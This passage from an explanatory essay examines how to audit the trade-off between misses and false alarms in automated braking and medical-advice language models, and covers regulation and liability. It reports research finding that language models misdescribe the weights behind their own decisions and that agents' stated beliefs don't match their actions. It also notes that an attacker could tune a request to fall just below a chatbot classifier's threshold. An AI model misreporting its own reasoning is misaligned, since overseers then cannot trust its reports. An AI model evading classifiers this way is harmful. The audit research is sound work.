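- The auditor knows the true probability of a hazard in every case, which Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge is rarely so in practice.
- The decision-maker minimises expected cost.
- The cost depends only on the decision and the truth.
- Each decision is a single yes or no, although a real car can slow a little and look again.

Laidlaw and Russell can relax the second assumption. A hurried doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate, much as a braking rule might use camera data but not lidar data. If the auditor knows which evidence the decision-maker uses, the auditor can still recover the exact *c*. Otherwise, recovering it requires further conditions and many more decisions.

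Even a correct *c* needs interpreting. If a car detects people too late for braking to help much, its *c* will be high no matter how much its designers value a life.

### A test on medical advice

Language models are easier to audit this way because an auditor can ask them for a probability. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave several models descriptions of patients and asked, in separate queries, for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and for a recommendation. They inferred each model's cost ratio from the two sets of answers. This ratio varied widely between models and changed with the amount of reasoning allowed, so a hospital that switched models could unintentionally change how many emergencies it misses.

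Yamin and colleagues started from an earlier test in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, sent only 48 per cent of emergency patients to hospital, along with about 10 per cent of other patients. They think much of the shortfall in emergency referrals came from an unstated preference for avoiding needless ones, because the models they tested ranked patients well. Given one emergency and one other case, each model ranked the emergency higher at least 95 per cent of the time.

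Their figures support this explanation only in part. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a model that ranks patients that well should catch about 85 per cent of emergencies at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. The service caught 48 per cent. Yamin and colleagues also told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as a needless referral. The share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50 per cent, with no increase in needless referrals. Lowering a threshold would normally have increased both, so no single weighting of the two errors explains the result. The researchers acknowledge the gap and suggest that the service may not have weighed the errors consistently. They could not test the original version, which is no longer available.

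Asking a model how it weighs the two errors is simpler but unreliable. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, compared the weights that models reported with the weights that best explained their choices in four diagnosis tasks. They allowed for some randomness in the choices and for a third option, deferring the decision. All the models struggled to describe the weights that explained their own decisions.

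### Scoring perception errors by their effect on driving

An auditor who can access only the perception system has no decisions to analyze. Standard benchmarks help little because they count all errors equally.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, let a planner decide which errors matter. The procedure is:

1. Train a planner on recorded drives to predict where a car will go, given the true positions of the objects around it.
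2. Give it the true objects in a new scene, and record the probability it assigns to each position of the car over the next four seconds or so.
3. Repeat this with the objects that the detector reported.
4. Measure how far the two forecasts differ.

For the last step they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

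Here *P* is the forecast from the true objects and *Q* is the forecast from the detected objects. Suppose, for simplicity, that the car can only stop or carry on. If the true objects give a 90 per cent chance of stopping, but the detected objects give 10 per cent because the detector missed a pedestrian, the score is 1.76. If the detector instead missed a distant parked car and the forecast didn't change, the score is zero.

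To test the metric, the researchers created pairs of flawed detections that the metric and a standard benchmark score ranked in opposite order of danger. In 730 responses covering 75 scenes, people's judgments matched the planner-based metric 79 per cent of the time. Some of their comments suggested that they hadn't fully understood the task.

The metric has its own trade-off, because it implicitly gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight. In the simplified example, a phantom pedestrian that raises the chance of stopping from 10 to 90 per cent scores 1.76, the same as the miss. The metric can identify errors that change the driving, but somebody still has to judge how bad each change is.

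A planner-based score also ignores detection errors that happen not to affect the plan at that moment. The tested detector scored best on a scene where it detected several people who weren't there, which made no difference because the car was waiting at a light. The scores depend on the planner too, so *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns against comparing scores from different planners. If a planner has learned to give little weight to cyclists, a detector that misses them will score well.

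Newer metrics use physical quantities instead of a learned planner. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) scores a false alarm by the total speed a car would lose in reacting to it, and a miss by the hardest braking it would make necessary. In one recording, a phantom object ahead of the car lasted 19 seconds and would have slowed the car by a total of 26 km/h. In another, the detector missed a real vehicle for about 16 seconds, which would have required braking at up to 2.4 metres per second squared. Between 65 and 93 per cent of the errors in the paper's tests fell below the thresholds chosen for a critical error.

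Lost speed and hard braking have different units, so this approach leaves the user to decide explicitly how to weigh misses against false alarms. But it measures effort instead of harm, so missing a pedestrian can score the same as missing a lorry at the same distance. Kaul and colleagues present the metrics as a way to find errors worth examining, not as a substitute for tests in which the whole system drives.

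Some metrics predict how the whole system performs. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares several scores with the collision rate in simulated driving. The correlation was 0.70 for mean average precision, the usual benchmark score, and 0.93 for a score that also checks whether the detector draws each object at least as large and as near as it really is. This check is deliberately one-sided, so a detector that drew everything slightly too large and too near would pass it, and a car using that detector might brake more often than necessary. The comparison would not have revealed this because it used only collisions. An auditor should plot needless braking against the same scores before using one to choose a detector.

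### Repeating the measurements by group

A total can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. In the invented sweep, lengthening the delay from 0.5 seconds to one second raised serious injuries from 1.6 to 3.0 per million kilometres. If injuries to pedestrians rose from 1.2 to 2.8 while injuries to vehicle occupants fell from 0.4 to 0.2, the longer delay made occupants safer and pedestrians less safe.

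The auditor should therefore repeat each measurement for the groups that the errors might affect, including groups such as children, for whom researchers have measured gaps in detection. False alarms involve no pedestrian to classify, so the auditor can instead sort them by who was in the car and who was behind it, such as a motorcyclist or a lorry driver.

A higher miss rate for one group can come from weaker evidence or from a higher threshold. Suppose a car brakes for anything with at least a 5 per cent chance of being a person. If half of the children in its path get a probability of only 3 per cent, it will miss those children, although its implied cost ratio is 19 for everyone. A car that brakes at 5 per cent for adults and 10 per cent for children has ratios of 19 and 9, so it treats a missed child as less than half as bad as a missed adult. Laidlaw and Russell show how to distinguish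 these cases by estimating *c* separately for each group. Equal values mean that the system treats equally strong evidence equally, but it may still miss one group more often, as in the first example, where the children need a better detector.

To measure a system's threshold for a particular group, an auditor needs borderline decisions that involve that group. If wheelchair users make up one pedestrian in 1,000, measuring the threshold for them would take about 1,000 times as much ordinary driving as measuring it for pedestrians overall. Staged or simulated scenes are usually the only practical source of these decisions.

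### Values and mistaken beliefs

All these inferences from behaviour assume that the system acts on the same probabilities as the auditor. It may not. Let *o* be the true odds that a hazard is present, and suppose the software multiplies them by *k* because it is miscalibrated. If *R* is its cost ratio, it brakes when

$$k\,o\,R > 1$$

Its behaviour depends only on the product of *k* and *R*. Here are two cars that behave identically:

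| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| True probability at which it starts to brake | 2% | 2% |
| Probability its software assigns at that point | 2% | 0.2% |
| Cost ratio it acts on | 49 | 499 |
| What needs correcting, if it brakes too late | The weight on misses | The probabilities |

If Car B understates the odds by the same factor in every scene, nobody can distinguish it from Car A by watching it drive. The difference matters when somebody tries to improve the cars. An engineer could compensate for Car B's mistake by making its cost ratio ten times as large, but if a later update corrected the probabilities, the car would start braking for hazards with a 0.02 per cent chance of being real.

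Economists have known of a similar problem for decades. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives the example of a woman who thinks her paralysed husband has a 10 per cent chance of recovery. Her bets on his recovery don't reveal this figure, because money would be worth more to her if he were well enough to enjoy it with her. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, called the problem "serious" but accepted it for lack of a better method.

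Tsakas proposes measuring a person's belief about an outcome she cares about by asking her to bet on something in which she has no stake. Suppose a woman's husband has an even chance of receiving a new drug or a placebo. She bets on which he received, first supposing that he has recovered and then supposing that he hasn't. If her answers put the chance of the placebo at 25 and 56.25 per cent respectively, Bayes' theorem implies that she originally gave him a 10 per cent chance of recovering on the placebo. The method works for anyone who can answer hypothetical questions and updates beliefs consistently. A braking controller can't answer such questions, and a language model may not update consistently.

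*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that any behaviour fits any set of goals, given a suitable assumption about how the system turns goals into actions. A car that protects pedestrians competently behaves exactly like one whose goal is to hit them but whose planner always picks the worst action for that goal. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are about equally complex. An observer therefore has to add assumptions about how the system makes decisions, which can't be derived from its behaviour alone.

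For engineered systems, the auditor can often check those assumptions. With the software's internal probabilities and the recordings, the auditor can measure two things separately. The internal probability at which the car starts to brake gives the cost ratio it acts on. Comparing the internal probabilities with how often hazards were present shows how well calibrated they are. Given enough borderline scenes, these two measurements would distinguish Car A from Car B in an afternoon.

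An internal score can't automatically be read as a probability, because extra weight on missed pedestrians in training raises it above the true probability. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (2022) shows, for a network that detects pneumonia, that correcting the scores for the training loss makes them well calibrated. An auditor therefore needs the training weights too. The audit must also use whichever of the system's many internal probabilities controls the brakes, since a detector may assign a 99 per cent probability to a pedestrian whose track the next stage has just deleted.

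A learned policy or a language model may have no single stored number that plays this role. Researchers can ask a language model for a probability or train a second, smaller model to estimate one from its internal activity. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tried both on models that moved through simple grid worlds. The models' reported uncertainty fell as they neared a decision, but changes in particular beliefs didn't consistently explain changes in the action they favoured. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) develops tests of whether a model's stated beliefs fit its actions, without assuming that it always picks the best action. If a model fails these tests, researchers can't use its stated probabilities to separate *k* from *R*.

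## Who sets the trade-off and what an auditor can see

Only the developer has the data needed for most of these measurements. Often no single person there chose the trade-off. The supplier of a camera or radar decides which detections to pass on. The carmaker's engineers then set thresholds, delays and speed limits, and a safety board or senior manager may approve the result. Regulators and rating organisations influence all of them through tests. In April 2025, for example, the IIHS raised the speed in its AEB test from 25 to 43 mph, according to the NTSB. The change gave manufacturers a reason to miss fewer stopped cars at 43 mph, but did not limit the false alarms they could accept in exchange.

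Splitting the work between companies can hide the combined effect of their choices. A supplier may filter out weak radar echoes without knowing that the carmaker will also require the camera to confirm what the radar detects. UN working groups are now discussing whether regulators could approve a driving system separately from the car it goes into. A British paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks UN vehicle rules, warns that suppliers might then withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

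### What outsiders can learn

Crash investigations reveal the most because the NTSB can subpoena documents and data. Its investigations made Uber's one-second delay and Ford's 65 mph rule public. But it investigates few crashes, and vehicles don't always record the data it needs. In the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash, the Ford's computer stored a request for a warning chime but not whether the chime sounded. Neither of the two Fords that crashed recorded whether its speed-limit function was on.

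Federal rules don't require cars to record how partial automation behaves, so Ford chose what to store. The cars also didn't automatically alert Ford to the crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash almost two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when NTSB investigators asked about it.

In March 2026 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require data recording in new cars with partial automation. Its summary of the proposed data lists whether each system was available and engaged, any time it would not activate, driver alerts and faults. The summary doesn't mention confidence levels or discarded detections, which an auditor would need to tell whether automatic emergency braking had nearly activated or had detected nothing. NHTSA doesn't have to follow the recommendation.

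Recall notices cover a whole fleet and often appear within months, but the company writes them. In their notices, Waymo did not define the utility pole's damage score, and Cruise did not estimate how often its new rule would leave cars blocking a lane. Recalls also concern defects, so the notices don't cover trade-offs that the company considers correct.

Voluntary safety reports mostly give totals, such as crashes per million miles. In *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), the law professor William Widen discusses a document that the self-driving company Aurora filed with the US financial regulator when it went public. He found it unclear whether Aurora would remove its safety drivers only once it was confident that the software was safer than a human, or earlier, in the hope that the software would improve.

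All three sources contain more information about misses than about false alarms. A miss can leave a wrecked car and a police file, while a needless stop usually leaves at most a complaint from the driver.

### What the safety standards require

Koopman argues in the same discussion that no company should deploy a driverless car without following ISO 26262, ISO 21448, UL 4600 and a cybersecurity standard. The industry wrote these standards itself, yet Koopman says many developers won't commit to them. (Koopman was the main technical contributor to UL 4600.)

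UL 4600 requires the developer to provide a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. For perception, the developer has to argue that the sensors and object classes suit the places where the car will drive, and that the remaining misses and false alarms are acceptable. ISO 21448 requires the developer to find the conditions in which sensors or software fall short, set criteria for how much risk may remain, and show that the car meets them. Both missed braking and unwanted braking can count as hazards. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles and calls for safety requirements for the learned parts of the system, a justification of the training and test data, and an argument that the remaining errors are tolerable.

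None of the three appears to require the developer to state how many false alarms it accepted to avoid one miss. An auditor can't work out that number from a safety case that gives both error rates only at the chosen setting. In the invented sweep of braking delays, finding the range of values that fitted a half-second delay required the results for shorter and longer delays.

### The UN regulation and Britain's safety principles

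In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they were expected to take effect in about a month, but the version for countries that approve vehicles before sale, UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, binds manufacturers only where a country writes it into its own law. In the United States, NHTSA is revising voluntary guidance and taking comments until July 2027.

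The UN rules require an audited safety management system, a safety case, testing, monitoring of cars in use and a data recorder. The car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of the draft rules by the law firm Sidley, notes that they do not set a single performance measure. A developer therefore has to defend its trade-off to an approval authority, but the public might never see it.

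An April 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require the recorder to keep images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. That window would have covered the Tempe crash from the first detection. Images show who was in the road, but not what probability the software assigned to that person. Japan has raised a related concern that when a single learned network drives the car, investigators may be unable to reproduce the network's decision or find its cause, even with complete data.

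Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to publish safety principles and consider them when deciding whether a car may drive itself. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposed ten principles and set the standard at "careful and competent" human driving. The consultation on these principles closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and the government had not published the final principles by early December. Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary papers, reports that the full regulatory framework should be ready by late 2027.

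Under draft principle 2, cars should drive smoothly, which favours fewer false alarms. Under principle 3, they should respond to hazards proactively, which favours fewer misses. Neither principle specifies how much smoothness a car should give up to avoid a miss.

The department rejected a numerical target, partly because British trials will be too small to show whether a system meets it. This is a strong objection for rare outcomes such as fatal crashes. If human drivers had one fatal crash every 200 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no worse. The objection is much weaker for needless braking, which is common enough to measure in a small trial.

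Under principle 6, cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The department cites Waymo research covering 56.7 million miles, in which injury crashes were 92 per cent lower for pedestrians and 82 per cent lower for both cyclists and motorcyclists than with human drivers. By these figures, all three groups gained, and the settings affected only how much each one gained. The figures don't separate out children or wheelchair users, so an auditor can't use them to check whether the cars meet principle 6 for the people who are hardest to detect.

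### Why a company might not write it down

Companies have a legal reason to leave a trade-off unstated. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) describes two experiments with almost 700 people eligible for jury service. They read about a carmaker that had rejected a safer electrical design, which would have cost $40 million, or $400 a car, and prevented ten expected deaths. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. Participants decided whether to also punish the company with punitive damages.

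| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis of costs and risks | 85% | 1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, as the court had | About the same | 3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, as regulators then did | No lower | 10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer that the company did not use | 89% | 3 million |
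| Analysis, with an explanation of how such studies had improved safety | 76% | 1 million |

Jurors made the largest award against the carmaker that placed the highest value on a life. Viscusi suggests they treated the company's figure as a starting point that the penalty had to exceed.

Participants may also have thought that four million dollars was a reasonable price for preventing a death. The US Department of Transportation now values preventing a death at 14.2 million dollars, and by that figure the carmaker should have made the change, even allowing for inflation. The participants' view could explain why most of them favoured punishment in every version, but not why the award grew with the company's valuation. The experiments were surveys, in which nobody deliberated with other jurors or heard lawyers argue. With roughly 100 people per version, the difference between 85 and 76 per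 cent could be chance.

Jurors in real cases have reacted similarly, though sometimes with better reason. In 1999 a jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after a fuel-tank fire burned six people. A GM memo had valued preventing such fires at $2.20 per new car, and the plaintiffs said a safer tank position would have cost $8.59. Viscusi recalculates the benefit as $77 per car, using economists' estimate at the time of $7 million per life. The jurors who thought GM had undervalued life were therefore right by the standards of cost-benefit analysis.

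Viscusi believes that verdicts like this led carmakers to stop writing such analyses. As evidence, Viscusi cites a 315-page report that GM commissioned on a faulty ignition switch linked to 13 deaths. The report mentions no study weighing safety against cost. That is suggestive, but GM may have had other reasons for not doing one.

The same incentive would apply to thresholds. Suppose one team decides that failing to detect a pedestrian is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, writes this down and sets its threshold at 1 per cent. Another team leaves the threshold at a default of 50 per cent and writes nothing down. The second team's car is far more dangerous to pedestrians, but only the first team has a memo that a lawyer could use to tell a jury that the team weighed pedestrians' lives against needless stops.

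Viscusi proposes a legal safe harbour for companies whose analysis followed federal procedures and used the government's value of a statistical life. The company could use the analysis in its defence, but the plaintiff could not introduce it. The idea has a precedent in US law, which already keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of damages suits. But the safe harbour would let a company show only the analyses that help it. A fairer version might let both sides introduce the analysis but forbid punitive damages merely for having made it.

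### Who should decide

Engineers best understand how the settings interact, and a mistake about those interactions can kill people regardless of anyone's values. But engineers have no special knowledge of how bad a death is compared with a delay, and they work for a company whose customers notice phantom braking every week and will probably never hit a pedestrian. Koopman adds that a company managing its financial risk can end up providing less safety than most people would accept, if settling a few lawsuits costs less than a better design.

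A regulator answers to elected politicians and can consider people who never bought the car. But it depends on developers for data, and a number written into law may be out of date after the next software update. Regulators have also left much of the decision to companies. FMVSS 127, for example, sets detailed requirements for braking but tests for false alarms in only two scenes.

Asking the public about the trade-off would give a say to the people who bear the risk. Widen objects that ethics is not a matter of opinion that a poll can settle. There is also a practical problem. In Chan and colleagues' survey, the groups that rated overlooking a human as most serious got a network that overlooked more humans. In government workshops in Britain, people readily described careful driving in terms of behaviour but seldom in statistics. The public can therefore say what it wants from a car, but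 somebody else has to turn that into a setting. Showing people the injuries and needless stops that result from each setting might work better than asking them how serious each kind of error is in the abstract.

Courts can compel evidence and hear from someone who was actually hurt, which the other three may never do. But they see the error that caused the injury and not the errors that the same setting prevented. A jury that hears from a pedestrian's family doesn't hear from the motorcyclists who avoided a crash because the car didn't brake unnecessarily. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that judges misjudged risks less than jurors did. Lempert's *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* disputes related research by Hastie and Viscusi, which concluded that hindsight makes juries poor at setting punitive damages.

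The objection to regulators seems the easiest to answer, because it is mostly about missing information, which the law could require developers to supply. Engineers would still measure the trade-off, and courts could punish a company that gave the regulator false figures.

### What a disclosure could contain

Publishing every exact threshold would have drawbacks. Koopman points out that if cars gave priority to hospital staff and recognised them by their scrubs, other pedestrians would start wearing scrubs. A driver who knew exactly how small a gap makes a driverless car brake could cut in front of one with little risk. An attacker who knew a chatbot classifier's threshold could adjust a request to score just below it. Competitors would also learn from the figures. A threshold also means little to anyone who doesn't know how well the scores are calibrated.

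These are reasons to give exact thresholds only to regulators and crash investigators, not to keep everything secret. Drivers would have benefited from knowing Ford's 65 mph rule, and it is hard to see how anyone could have exploited it. Error rates are much less useful to an attacker than the thresholds that produce them.

A disclosure could have five entries for each important setting. The middle column below uses the invented half-second braking delay as an example, and the last column uses the information about Ford's rule in the NTSB's account.

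| Entry | Half-second delay before hard braking | Ford's 65 mph rule |
|---|---|---|
| The setting | Hard braking waits 0.5 seconds | Above 65 mph, cruise control does not slow for vehicles never detected moving |
| Both error rates | 60 needless stops and 1.6 serious injuries per million km, with the results for 0.2 seconds and 1 second | Neither |
| The people exposed | Pedestrians, 1.2 of the injuries; vehicle occupants, 0.4 | Surrounding traffic, for false alarms |
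| The reason | The limit on needless stops and the evidence for it | The software might mistake signs, overpasses or bridge abutments for stopped vehicles |
| The approver | A named manager, with the date and software version | Not named |

The error rates would take more work to produce than any other entry, but nobody can check the reason without them. The approver's name takes almost no work to record. An investigator would then know whom to question, and one person would have to look at the combined effect of settings that a supplier and several teams had chosen separately.
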